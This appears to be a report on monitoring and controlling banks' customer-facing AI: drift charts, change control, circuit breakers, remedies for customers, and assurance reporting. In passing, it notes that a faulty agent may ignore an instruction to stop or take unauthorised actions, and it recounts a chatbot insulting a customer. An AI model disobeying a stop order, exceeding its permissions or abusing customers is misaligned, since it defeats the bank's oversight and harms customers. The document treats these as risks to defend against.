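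A bank can track differences between groups by adding up small gaps over time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies this idea to the gap between groups in the share of people who receive a favourable decision. The method ignores gaps of up to 0.11, or 11 percentage points, adds up any excess, and raises an alert when the sum passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each time and triggers the alert on the third observation, while a steady gap of 0.10 never triggers it. The paper uses simulated data, not observations of drift in a live system.

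### The cumulative-sum chart

On a normal day, the example bank's checker flags about 3,363 conversations. Chance alone would typically move that count up or down by about 58 (one standard deviation). If serious errors double, the checker flags about 30 more conversations a day, or half a standard deviation.

An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a single day is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. It would take about 160 days, on average, to notice the doubling. For small changes like this, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends charts that accumulate past observations. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is one of these. The bank sets it up and runs it as follows:

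1. Measure a baseline while the system is working well. Here it is 3,363 flags a day.
2. Choose an allowance, the part of each day's excess that the chart ignores. A common choice is half a standard deviation, or 29 flags.
3. Each day, subtract the baseline and the allowance from the number of flags, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. Five standard deviations, or 290 flags, is a common limit.

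As a formula:

today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + today's flags − 3,363 − 29)

Five days might look like this:

| Day | Flags | Flags minus 3,392 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,350 | −42 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,440 | +48 | 48 |
| 3 | 3,412 | +20 | 68 |
| 4 | 3,371 | −21 | 47 |
| 5 | 3,455 | +63 | 110 |

None of these days would stand out on an ordinary chart, but the total is already more than a third of the way to the limit.

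Statisticians judge such a chart by its average run length, the number of observations they expect before an alarm. A standard approximation, due to David Siegmund, is:

average run length = (e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) ÷ 2*d*²

Here *d* is the size of the change minus the allowance, and *b* is the limit plus 1.166, all in standard deviations. With no change, *d* is −0.5, and the chart gives a false alarm about once every 940 days. When serious errors double, *d* is almost exactly zero, and the formula reduces to *b*²:

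(5 + 1.166)² = 38 days

The delay is long partly because the allowance of 29 flags cancels nearly all of the 30 extra flags, so the total reaches the limit only by chance. The common allowance suits changes of a full standard deviation. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends an allowance of half the change a user wants to detect. Here, that allowance is a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 15 flags. With this allowance and a limit of 490 flags, false alarms stay equally rare and the average delay falls to about 30 days. By then, about 1,000 more customers than usual would have suffered a serious error. The chart detects larger changes much sooner. Even with the common settings, it would raise an alarm in about two days if serious errors increased tenfold.

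### Why the real delay may differ

These figures assume that errors double suddenly and stay doubled, that the baseline is exactly right, that one day's count does not affect the next, and that the counts otherwise vary only by chance. A bank's daily counts also vary with paydays, holidays and the weather. If they varied twice as much as chance alone would produce, a chart with the same rate of false alarms would take about 80 days to detect the doubling in errors.

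A 1% rise in the number of conversations would add about 34 to the checker's daily flags, slightly more than a doubling of serious errors would add. The bank should therefore chart flags as a share of conversations and compare each day with the same day in previous weeks.

The checker can drift too. If its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.01%, it would flag 33 more conversations a day, which would look the same on the chart as a doubling of serious errors. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on monitoring search and recommendation systems, warns that a supplier may change the model behind a checker without notice. After every run, its software records the grading model, average scores and alert rate, then compares them with earlier baselines. The example bank could also have the checker regrade the same few thousand old conversations every day. Since those conversations never change, a lasting shift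 in the verdicts must come from the checker.

The example bank can detect a doubling in errors much faster by charting the errors its reviewers confirm. If they clear the queue daily and recognise every error in it, they confirm about 30 a day, and a doubling raises this to 60. The standard deviation at 30 a day is only about 5.5, so an alarm should follow within two days. Even if reviewers recognised only 70% of the errors, the count would rise from 21 to 42. The chart of flags is still worth keeping for uses where nobody reviews the whole queue, and for when reviewers fall behind.

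A monthly random sample of 2,000 conversations is almost useless for detecting a doubling in the rate of serious errors from 1 to 2 per 10,000 conversations. The expected number of these errors in the sample rises only from 0.2 to 0.4, so about two out of three samples would still contain none. A sample of 30,000 would contain six serious errors on average instead of three, but reviewers would still find three or fewer about 15% of the time.

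Researchers have tried to detect drift from the text of conversations rather than from counts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic methods require a known or simple baseline distribution, which is impractical for free text. Alarm rules may also fail when the model changes. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. A cumulative-sum chart detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler rule, based on a different signal, detected 11 and 16 but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable dialogues. A bank should therefore reset its baselines and limits whenever it changes the assistant's model.

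### Controlling changes

A bank can prevent some drift by controlling when its AI system changes. Some suppliers let a bank stay on a fixed version of a model. The bank should record that version, its instructions and the documents it uses as a single release, so that it can restore all three if something goes wrong. Staying on one version only postpones a model change, because suppliers eventually retire old models. Customers' questions and the bank's prices can also change in the meantime.

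Before changing any part of a release, the bank repeats the tests that the AI passed before launch and compares the old and new versions question by question. Suppose both answer 2,940 of 3,000 questions correctly. The new version could still fail 30 questions that the old one answered correctly, if it also fixes 30 of the old one's errors. If the 30 new failures all concern bereavement, the bank should reject the update.

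The bank next releases the update to a small share of customers, as it did at launch, and keeps everyone else on the old version. Because both versions handle questions from the same month, at the same prices, a difference between them probably comes from the update. With 1% of Tier 3 conversations, a fault in one reply in 100 would show up about 20 times a day. Rare errors are harder to detect. Reviewers who read all 60,000 conversations in a month would expect six serious errors from a sound version and 12 from one with twice the error rate. If the bank rejected any version with 11 or more, it would wrongly reject the sound one about 4% of the time and accept the worse one about 35% of the time. The small release still protects customers, since 99% of them aren't exposed to the new version's faults during the trial.

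Some security fixes can't wait a month. For these, the bank could run a shorter set of tests the same day, release the fix, and complete the remaining tests afterwards with closer review.

All this requires notice from suppliers. If the example bank needs two weeks for tests and a month for a limited release, its contract should require at least two months' notice of a new model, and access to the old one in the meantime. The bank can't rely on the contract alone, because a supplier may not regard a small adjustment as a new model. It can also ask the assistant the same 200 questions every day, which costs little. If an unannounced update makes 2% of answers wrong, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will be wrong.

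### Alerts from hundreds of systems

A false alarm rate that is reasonable for one control chart becomes a burden across a large bank. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a standard control chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations. A bank that charts six daily signals for each of 430 AI uses has 2,580 charts and would get about seven false alarms a day. If it also split each signal by ten customer groups, it would get about 70. At two hours per investigation, those would take 140 hours a day, or 4,200 hours in a 30-day month. At the example bank, where each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviews, that would take up all the review time of 35 reviewers.

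Teams that can't keep up may start closing alerts unread, including the real ones. A bank should first decide how many false alarms its staff can investigate, then set the limits to match. If the bank could accept one a day across its 2,580 charts, each chart could have one about every 2,580 days. The chart that detects a doubling in 30 days would then take only about eight days longer. This small delay would prevent many false alarms, but a bank should keep tighter limits for payments and other Tier 1 uses. It should also be careful about adding more alarm rules to ordinary charts, because *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that these greatly increase false alarms.

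Grouping alarms by model also helps. If the register shows that 40 uses share a model and 25 of them raise alarms on the same morning, one team should investigate the model instead of 25 owners each looking for a separate fault.

Some banks take their thresholds from credit scoring. The population stability index compares the current mix of cases with an earlier one. For each category, an analyst calculates:

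(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is the sum of the results. *Continuous Monitoring for AI Models* (Leung, 2026) describes a value above 0.20 as the standard trigger for revalidating a model. That would be a poor threshold for the example bank's conversations. If Tier 2 subjects such as debt and bereavement doubled from 9% to 18% of conversations, and Tier 3 shrank from 60% to 51%, the index would be only about 0.08. The bank would have 900,000 more sensitive conversations a month without an alert. A threshold should depend on the harm a change could do, which a general statistical convention doesn't account for.

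### Published experience

Banks and supervisors appear to have published few accounts of drift in live generative systems that state how long a fault lasted or how many customers it affected. Guidance is easier to find. Singapore's MAS issued the final version of its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in stages between October 2027 and October 2028. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they list monitoring and change management among the controls firms should apply and review regularly. The earlier draft also called for firms to monitor suppliers' AI and periodically review the combined risk from all uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes that the toolkit MAS released in March 2026 includes case studies from financial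 institutions.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes monitoring for a product with hundreds of millions of users and strict privacy limits, though its developers do not identify it as a bank's. The monitoring software uses only structured summaries of users' requests to track how the mix of requests changes. This could suit a bank that can't let its monitoring staff read customers' messages. The summaries carried some information about users' satisfaction, but the researchers leave the connection with answer quality to future work.

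Surveys suggest that banks often find problems after launch. KESQ's *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of more than 500 financial services leaders by Sinch, which sells customer communications software. Nearly seven in ten organisations using AI agents in communications had withdrawn one at least once, and the rate was higher among those with the most governance. The article suggests that a low rate may indicate poor monitoring. That is plausible, but the survey also found that firms with stronger controls were further ahead in deploying AI, so they may have had more agents to withdraw.

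## Stopping a failing system and repairing the harm

When an AI system is harming customers, the bank has to stop it, serve those customers another way and preserve the evidence. Then it has to find everyone affected, repair the harm and report what happened. The bank should assign these responsibilities before launch, because a fault that reaches 5,000 customers a day leaves little time to decide who is in charge.

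### Who may stop a system, and when

The register names an owner who can switch off each AI use, but the owner may be asleep when it fails. The example bank therefore lets any duty manager suspend a use without asking permission. Both the owner and compliance staff must agree before it restarts. The bank also promises not to punish managers for mistaken stops, because a manager who fears blame will wait for more evidence.

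Some failures are too fast for a person to stop. A circuit breaker is software that suspends a system automatically when a count passes a limit. According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework points to circuit breakers for agents, along with rate limits and kill switches. The example bank's triggers could look like this:

| Trigger | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent attempts over 400 actions in an hour (the average is 139) | Software | Suspend its permission to make payments |
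| A customer sees someone else's account details | Duty manager | Cut the assistant's access to accounts |
| Reviewers confirm the same wrong fee in three conversations | Duty manager | Send questions about that fee to staff |
| A monitoring chart raises an alarm with no known cause | Owner | Investigate that day; suspend the use if reviewers confirm errors |

A trigger such as "significant customer harm" would be too vague, because people would argue about whether the harm was significant while it continued.

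Most of these first steps remove one permission or subject and leave the rest of the system running, which is much cheaper than switching everything off. If an employee costs about £35 an hour and needs ten minutes for each conversation, moving 5,000 fee questions a day to staff costs about £29,000 a day. Moving every Tier 3 conversation would cost about £1.2 million a day. But if an agent is exceeding its authority and nobody knows how, the bank can't tell which permission to remove and should switch the agent off completely.

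The bank should stop a faulty agent by revoking the credentials it uses to reach the payment system, because the agent may not obey an instruction to stop. The bank should then cancel any payments still waiting to go out. If a supplier runs the agent, the bank needs to be able to do this itself.

Outage plans are little help when an AI system is still running but giving wrong answers. They typically move customers to a backup copy of the system, and a backup that uses the same faulty document will make the same mistakes. Steptoe notes the OCC's concern about agents that keep running while taking unauthorised actions, which conventional technology controls may not catch.

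### Keeping a fallback that works

If the example bank's AI stopped completely, the bank would need about 13,900 employees to replace it, assuming each conversation took ten minutes. A bank that normally hands 5% of conversations to staff has about 694, so it has to decide in advance which customers get a person. Tier 1 and Tier 2 conversations alone would need about 1,390 people, twice as many as it has. Customers with simpler questions could use a published fee list or a scripted assistant with staff-approved answers.

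An AI system becomes harder to switch off as the bank saves money by cutting the staff who used to do its work. The bank can move the employees who answered fee questions back to that job if they still work there, but otherwise it has to recruit and train replacements, which may take months. The remaining staff get out of practice, and the written procedures may be out of date. A manager who knows that staff can't handle the work without the system will also hesitate to stop it when it is failing.

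Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) discovered, before the staff it was cutting had left, that it still needed them. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which it planned to replace with a voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Crozier (2025) explains in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bot sorts incoming calls. CBA said the bot was reducing the number of calls. The union claims in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

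The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and on 21 August CBA reversed the 45 job cuts. The bank confirmed to Information Age that its assessment had been wrong. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) relays a newspaper report that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

CBA's mistake lasted about a month after the announcement, and employees exposed it. The bank does not appear to have published how many customers waited longer as a result. The reported failure was in the bank's forecast of how much work would remain for people, rather than in the bot's answers. If CBA had found out after the employees left, it could not have corrected the mistake by letting them stay.

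A bank can test its fallback with tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an invented failure. National Law Review recommends including AI in these exercises. They show whether people know who makes the decisions, but not whether staff would be available to take over customer conversations. To test that, the example bank could send a random 1% of Tier 3 conversations to staff for a day. Those 2,000 conversations would occupy 56 people for six hours each. The bank would record how long customers waited, how many gave up and how often employees gave wrong answers.

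Testing the fallback team with a small increase in work would probably overstate how well it can cope, because a team that can handle a small increase may still be overwhelmed by the full volume. The bank should also send the team all customer questions on one subject, such as card fees, on a busy day. It should repeat that test before it lets any of the fallback staff leave.

### The records of one interaction

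A hurried fix can destroy the evidence of a fault. For example, replacing a faulty document may erase the only copy of it. Before changing anything, staff should copy the documents, instructions and settings in use, and suspend any automatic deletion of logs.

To reconstruct a single interaction, the bank needs the conversation itself and five other records:

| Record | Example for a question about a fee | What it helps to establish |
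|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The question and the exact reply, with times | What the customer learned, and when |
| Model version | The supplier's version number and the settings | Whether an update caused the error |
| Instructions | The text that told the assistant how to behave that day | Whether an edit caused the error |
| Documents retrieved | Fee guide, version 17, second paragraph | Whether the source was wrong or the assistant misread it |
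| Actions taken | Looked up the card type; changed nothing | What the bank has to reverse |
| Human decisions | No reviewer saw the reply | Whether a person approved or missed the error |

The bank has to store the actual reply because the assistant might answer differently if staff asked the question again. If staff asked it to explain its earlier answer, it might give a plausible but false reason. Storage is cheap. If each record took 50 kilobytes, a month's 10 million records would fill 500 gigabytes, about as much as a laptop holds. The bank also has to restrict who can read the records because they contain private information.

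### Failures that lasted for years

The best-documented failures at this scale involve conventional software. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to decide whether struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. The tool overestimated the attorneys' fees for foreclosure, so some eligible borrowers seemed ineligible. Fortune (2018) reports that the error affected cases between March 2010 and April 2018. The bank wrongly refused 870 customers, and about 545 of them lost their homes.

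Wells Fargo learned of the error in 2013. According to NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, the bank concluded then that the error had not affected borrowers' chances, and did not reverse that conclusion until March 2018. The bank therefore took about three years to notice the fault and nearly five more to recognize the harm. A bank filing quoted in *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a law firm's web page, attributes the discovery to an internal review.

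The bank's first count of victims was also too low. Reuters' *Wells Fargo says internal error caused more home foreclosures than expected* reports that the bank had counted 625 wrongly refused customers in August 2018, but an expanded review found 870, so more than a quarter of them were missing from the first count.

The total cost of this error is hard to separate from that of Wells Fargo's other mortgage errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2022) that the bank had incorrectly denied loan modifications to qualified borrowers. GlobeSt (2022) quotes the order as putting compensation at $195 million or more, but this covers miscalculated fees as well as wrongful refusals. The CFPB also refers to thousands of improper refusals, a figure that probably includes other errors.

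Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency. The agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) show how a software fix left cash deposits unreported. In 2012 the bank introduced machines that accepted cash, and its reporting software searched for two transaction codes. That November, staff added a third code to fix an error message in online banking, but nobody added it to the search.

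CBA failed to report 53,506 deposits on time over nearly three years. The deposits were worth A$624.7 million, and 1,656 of the reports had links to money-laundering investigations. The bank had tested the reporting process at launch, before the change that broke it. The fault was discovered in August 2015 because AUSTRAC couldn't find reports for two deposits that the bank had mentioned in another document.

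The missing reports made up about 95% of those due from the machines but only 2.3% of all the bank's reports of this kind, so a chart of the total would have barely changed. If CBA had compared the number of large deposits at the machines with the number of reports, it would have noticed the gap almost immediately.

CBA took even longer to repair a separate fault. In October 2012 a data merger left a field blank for 778,370 accounts, so some automatic checks for money laundering did not work as intended. The bank found the coding error in June 2014 and by September had stopped it from affecting more accounts, but it did not restore full monitoring of the accounts already affected until October 2015. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored. CBA agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty for these and other failures. AUSTRAC expected it to be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate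 history.

A bank that uses AI can make the same mistakes. It may change one system without updating another that depends on it, decide too early that an error did no harm, or fix the cause but leave customers already harmed waiting for a remedy. Comparing results with an independent source, such as the billing system, helps find errors in AI systems too.

Customers harmed by an AI error are harder to find than those harmed by an error in conventional software. Conventional software gives the same result for the same inputs, so a bank that still has the old data can rerun every case through a corrected formula. CBA could find its missing reports by searching for one code. A generative assistant may quote the wrong fee to one customer and the right fee to the next, in different words, so the bank has to check what the assistant told each customer.

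### What is known about generative AI failures

Banks have published very little about their own generative AI failures. One public case involves Lia, a Romanian bank's assistant. Observator News' *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client "idiotule"* reports that a customer told Lia he was wasting his time with it, and that Lia called him an idiot and transferred him to an employee. The customer made the exchange public.

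The bank said that AI agents can, in rare cases, repeat the kind of language they encounter, and that it had changed the system. The report covers one conversation and doesn't establish whether Lia insulted anyone else. Insults are easier to notice than wrong fees, so news coverage is a poor guide to which errors are most common or costly. The Sinch survey also found a high rate of withdrawals, which KESQ attributes to governance failures. That rate suggests that most withdrawals never become public.

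### A wrong fee in 100,000 conversations

In this worked example, the example bank charges £5 for each cash withdrawal abroad, but someone uploads an old document that gives the fee as £2. The automatic checker uses the same document and raises no alarm. The assistant quotes the wrong fee in 5,000 conversations a day until a complaint exposes the error after 20 days:

5,000 × 20 = 100,000 conversations

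The duty manager sends questions about this fee to staff, and the bank preserves its records. It doesn't yet know the total, so it works through these steps:

1. **Date the fault.** The document log gives the time of the upload. Staff search from a few days earlier until a few days after the correction, in case other copies were in use.
2. **List the conversations that used the document.** The retrieval records identify 140,000.
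3. **Find the wrong answer.** A text search finds the £2 fee in 96,000 replies. A language model reads the other 44,000 conversations and finds 4,000 more that express it differently, such as "two pounds". People check samples of both groups.
4. **Look for missed cases.** Reviewers read 1,200 random conversations from the remaining 40,000. If none contains the error, the bank can be 95% confident that it has missed no more than about 100.
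5. **Look elsewhere.** Staff search other conversations for the same wrong fee, and use the register to find other systems that read the document.

Without retrieval records, the bank would have to run its checker, with a corrected fee list, on all 6.7 million conversations from those 20 days. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the checker would wrongly flag about 66,000 conversations.

The 100,000 conversations involve 80,000 customers, because some asked more than once. The bank compares the list with their accounts and divides them into three groups:

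| What happened next | Customers | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid £5 for withdrawals after hearing the fee was £2 | 24,000 | Refund £3 for each of 60,000 withdrawals | £180,000 |
| Made no withdrawals abroad and reported no loss | 55,000 | Send the correct fee and an invitation to report any loss | Small |
| Lost money in another way | 1,000 | An employee assesses each case; average payment £50 | £50,000 |

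Refunding everyone who paid the higher fee, without making them apply, is cheaper and fairer than trying to pay only those who relied on the wrong answer. Some of the 24,000 would have withdrawn the cash anyway, but identifying them would mean reading all 100,000 conversations, which would take 10,000 hours and cost about £347,000, nearly twice the refunds. Even then, the transcripts would rarely show who had relied on the answer.

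The bank's published terms may not protect it, even if they gave the correct fee. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong description of bereavement fares. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for chatbots' invented answers. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that even if a chatbot has no authority to change the terms, its answer may mislead a customer who reasonably relies on it. Reliance may be easier to defend when the chatbot is inside the customer's own account than when it gives out office hours on a public page.

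The third group includes customers pushed into an overdraft charge by the extra £3, which the bank can identify from its own records. Others may have turned down a competitor's cheaper card, and the bank will learn of those losses only if customers report them. If the document had overstated the fee, the bank would depend on customers to report most of the harm, because they would have avoided using the card and there would be no charge to refund.

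Refunds should cover withdrawals made before customers have had a reasonable time to read the correction, since some will already be travelling. Staff who did not prepare the list should check a sample of refunds, including some owed to customers who have since closed their accounts.

The bank should tell its compliance staff, senior managers and, where the rules require it, its supervisor before it has exact figures. CBA told AUSTRAC about its missing reports 16 days before it had finished filing them. The example bank could first report that an error may have affected up to 140,000 conversations, then lower the figure as it learns more. If a bank's first estimate is low and later rises, as Wells Fargo's did, the supervisor has reason to doubt its later estimates.

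Before the assistant answers questions about this fee again, staff should put the old document into a test copy of the system and confirm that the checker now catches the error.

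## Reporting the evidence and deciding whether to expand

Risk tiers, reviewers, checkers and monitoring charts may not convince anyone outside the teams that run them. For each important AI use, board members, auditors and supervisors need a specific claim, the evidence for it and a statement of what would prove it wrong. The bank can use the same evidence to decide whether the AI may handle more conversations or act with less oversight.

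### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated purpose. It has a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, uses this structure in its guidance on explaining AI, according to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a paper on judging whether records of AI agents' decisions are sufficient.

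Suppose the example bank claims that its card-fee assistant rarely makes a serious error, and offers 12,000 clean reviews as evidence. In its argument, the bank has to explain why those reviews support the claim. They support it well if a computer chose the interactions at random from the whole month, but hardly at all if a manager picked them from one quiet afternoon.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is about AI in physical machines, but its list of what an assurance case should state also suits a bank. The list includes the system and model versions, the tasks and conditions the claim covers, the system's authority, the acceptable risk, and the assumptions behind the evidence. It also includes the changes or observations that would require the operator to restrict or retest the system. The owner of an AI use is most likely to omit this last item, because it commits them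 to acting on bad news.

The paper also warns against adding up pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason, such as results from tests, a checker and reviewers that all rely on the same fee guide.

Older kinds of assurance case fit AI imperfectly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that existing classifications do not adequately cover systems that keep changing and behave differently in different contexts. A bank can partly solve this by specifying when each claim expires. A claim about November's version of the assistant should lapse when the supplier updates the model, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

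### A one-page report on the card-fee assistant

The report below covers one month of the example bank's card-fee assistant. The figures and the owner's name are invented. The assistant handles one million of the six million Tier 3 conversations, and the board has decided to accept fewer than 500 serious errors a month from it.

| Item | Report for November |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 500 of 1,000,000 conversations contained a serious error (1 in 2,000) |
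| Owner | Priya Shah, head of card services |
| Scope | Questions about card fees; model version 4.2, instructions version 12, fee guide version 17; no authority to waive or refund fees |
| Automatic checks | All 1,000,000 conversations checked; 10,089 flagged and reviewed; 72 serious errors confirmed |
| Random reviews | 12,000 of the 989,911 unflagged conversations; no serious errors |
| Test of reviewers | 160 of 200 planted errors found, or 80% (95% interval: 74% to 85%) |
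| Result | At least 72 serious errors and at most about 430 |
| Customers | 69 of the 72 cases put right; 3 still open |
| Assumptions | Reviewers find real errors as often as planted ones; the archive holds every conversation; nothing changed during the month |
| Known gaps | Only 120 random reviews involved customers over 85, so their error rate could be as high as 2.5%; nobody looked for harm that builds up over several conversations |
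| What would end the claim | A serious error in the random sample; reviewers finding far fewer planted errors; a new model or fee guide |
| Decision requested | Continue at the present volume |

The upper limit of 430 allows for errors that reviewers miss. At the low end of the interval, they find 74% of errors:

Errors among flagged conversations: 72 ÷ 0.74 = about 97

Errors among the rest: 3 ÷ (12,000 × 0.74) × 989,911 = about 334

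97 + 334 = about 430

The sum is probably too high, since it is calculated as if both groups had bad luck at once, but a board can safely act on an overestimate of the problem.

If reviewers had found one serious error in the random sample, the upper limit would have risen to about 625, and Shah could no longer have made the claim. The claim could still have been true. If there were 100 serious errors a month, the assumed Tier 3 rate, and the checker missed ten, reviewers would find one of those ten in the random sample about one month in 11. The bank should investigate the error, report that the claim has lapsed and draw a new sample the next month instead of adding reviews to the old one.

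A board cannot read a page like this for hundreds of uses. Morrison Foerster lists what the OCC thinks internal reports may include: material uses and their owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, remedies for customers, concentrations (such as many uses sharing one supplier) and assurance results. The example bank gives its board a full page for every Tier 1 and Tier 2 use, for the largest Tier 3 uses and for any use that breached its limit. Every other use gets one line.

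The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bank may report a misquoted fee with its other compliance failures. That is sensible, but the board also needs to see the AI figures together. Otherwise the problems caused by one faulty model could be split among the compliance, complaints and operations reports and look small in each. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026), which surveyed 135 senior bank leaders, found that few of the more advanced banks can see their exposure to AI separately from the existing risk categories.

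### Vague figures and testable ones

A bank's board can learn little from a report of "98% quality" without the sample size. If 98 of 100 reviewed conversations were good, the true share could be anywhere from 93% to 99.4%. With 9,800 good conversations out of 10,000, the range narrows to between 97.7% and 98.3%.

| Vague statement | What the board can't tell from it | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
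| "98% quality" | How many conversations anyone reviewed, and how bad the other 2% were | 9,800 of 10,000 random conversations passed; 1 of the 200 failures was serious |
| "We check every conversation" | How many errors the check finds | The checker flagged 450 of 500 planted errors |
| "A person is always in the loop" | Whether that person catches mistakes | Reviewers rejected 160 of 200 planted errors |
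| "No incidents this quarter" | Whether anybody looked | No serious errors in 12,000 random reviews; 40 complaints upheld |

*DEMM-Bench* deliberately degrades evidence and measures overclaiming, or drawing conclusions that go further than the evidence supports. A bank could test its own committees this way by having compliance staff submit a report with the sample size removed and checking whether the committee still approves it.

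### What each line of defence contributes

The business that runs the assistant makes the claim and supplies most of the records. Deloitte argues that the business function that expects to benefit from an AI use should also own its risks. This gives the owner a reason to turn down a use whose benefits don't justify its risks. The opinion article in American Banker suggests testing ownership by asking whether a bank could say, without first making a phone call, which individual, not just which committee, is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

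Risk and compliance staff set the limit with the board before anyone sees the results. They also draw the random sample, plant the errors and decide what counts as serious. If the card department did these things itself, it could meet its limit by choosing easier tests. Internal auditors then check the work of both groups.

The board should hear directly from the people who operate the controls. In Deloitte's survey, heads of AI governance scored their banks' monitoring and reporting at 55 out of 100 on average, while other senior executives scored theirs at 66. On procedures and controls, the scores were 58 and 67. Some of the gap may reflect differences between banks, because the two groups did not necessarily work at the same ones. The heads of governance scored the clarity of roles and responsibilities 20 points higher than the executives did, so they were not more pessimistic about everything.

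### How auditors repeat the work

Auditors can begin by drawing the random sample again. If compliance staff kept the full list of conversations, the software and the starting number for the random draw, the auditors should get the same 12,000 conversations. If the samples differ, somebody may have replaced awkward cases.

Experienced staff then reread some of those conversations without seeing the first verdicts. This is a good way to find out whether reviewers apply the definition of a serious error too loosely, but it can't reliably confirm that the sample contained no serious errors. If reviewers missed a single serious error among the 12,000 conversations, staff who reread 600 of them have only a 5% chance of coming across it.

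Auditors learn more by planting errors that neither the reviewers nor compliance staff know about. If they plant 50 and reviewers find 30, the detection rate is 60%, with an interval of 46% to 72%. That whole interval is below the range in Shah's report. Using its lower end raises the upper limit on serious errors from 430 to about 690, so the claim fails even though nobody has found another real error.

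The auditors should also trace each of the 72 confirmed errors to the customer's account to see whether the refund arrived. They should then work in the other direction, starting with 50 fee complaints that the bank upheld and looking up whether the checker flagged those conversations. Complaints are not a random sample, but if the checker flagged only 20 of the 50, the checker's owner would have to explain how it could detect 90% of errors.

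### How evidence has to grow with volume

A board usually cares about the number of customers harmed, while a sample limits the error rate. Suppose the board accepts at most *M* serious errors in *V* conversations a month. The highest acceptable rate is *M* ÷ *V*, and by the rule of three the bank needs about three clean reviews divided by that rate:

clean reviews needed = 3 × *V* ÷ *M*

If *M* stays the same, the number of reviews has to grow in proportion to the number of conversations. With a limit of 1,000 errors a month:

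| Conversations a month | Clean reviews needed | Reviewers | Yearly cost | Errors possible after only 30,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 3 | £125,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 30,000 | 25 | £1.25 million | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 250 | £12.5 million | 10,000 |

A bank that grew from 10 million to 100 million conversations and kept reviewing 30,000 could truthfully report the same result every month, fewer than 1 error in 10,000 conversations. But the number of customers who might have been harmed would have grown tenfold. The board would notice this increase only if the report gave the total number of conversations.

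Expansion requires a more accurate AI as well as more reviews. If the error rate stayed at 1 in 10,000, the AI would make 10,000 serious errors in 100 million conversations, and no amount of honest sampling could show that there were fewer than 1,000. The example bank already has this problem because its 1,000 errors a month are right at the limit. It would pass a test of 30,000 reviews only 5% of the time.

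The bank could instead limit its claim to errors that it fails to find and correct. Its checker misses about 100 serious errors a month. If reviewers correct all the others, a sample of 30,000 unflagged conversations has a 74% chance of supporting the claim that fewer than 1,000 go uncorrected. With 100 million conversations, the same checker would miss 1,000, reaching the limit again. This claim is reasonable for a misquoted fee that the bank can refund, but for payments that it can't recover, the bank should count every error, including those it corrects.

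### What oversight costs and what it buys

The example bank expects £300 million a year from AI. These are the yearly costs of the main ways to review its conversations, assuming for simplicity that reviewers recognise every error they read:

| Control | People | Yearly cost | What the bank gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every conversation | 8,333 | £417 million | All 12,000 serious errors a year |
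| Read a random 1% | 83 | £4.2 million | About 120 serious errors and a good estimate of the error rate |
| Run the checker and read its queue | 84 | £4.2 million, plus £1.2 million for software | About 10,800 serious errors |
| Read 30,000 random unflagged conversations a month | 25 | £1.25 million | An upper limit on what the checker misses |
| Approve every Tier 1 action | 83 | £4.2 million | A chance to stop wrong payments before they leave |
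| Watch Tier 2 conversations live | 63 | £3.1 million | Someone who can step in when a customer is distressed |

Reading every conversation would turn a £300 million gain into a £117 million loss. The checker, its queue, the random reviews of unflagged conversations, the approvals and the live monitoring would cost about £14 million, or just under 5% of the value target. Compliance staff, auditors and engineers would add to this, but even twice that amount would be less than a tenth of the target.

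The checker's queue is worth reading because the bank must not mislead customers, however small the sums, and because a single confirmed error may expose a fault that would otherwise reach thousands of people. Customers' average losses alone would not justify the expense, since the bank would spend £5.4 million a year on the checker and its reviewers to find errors that cost customers about £2.4 million.

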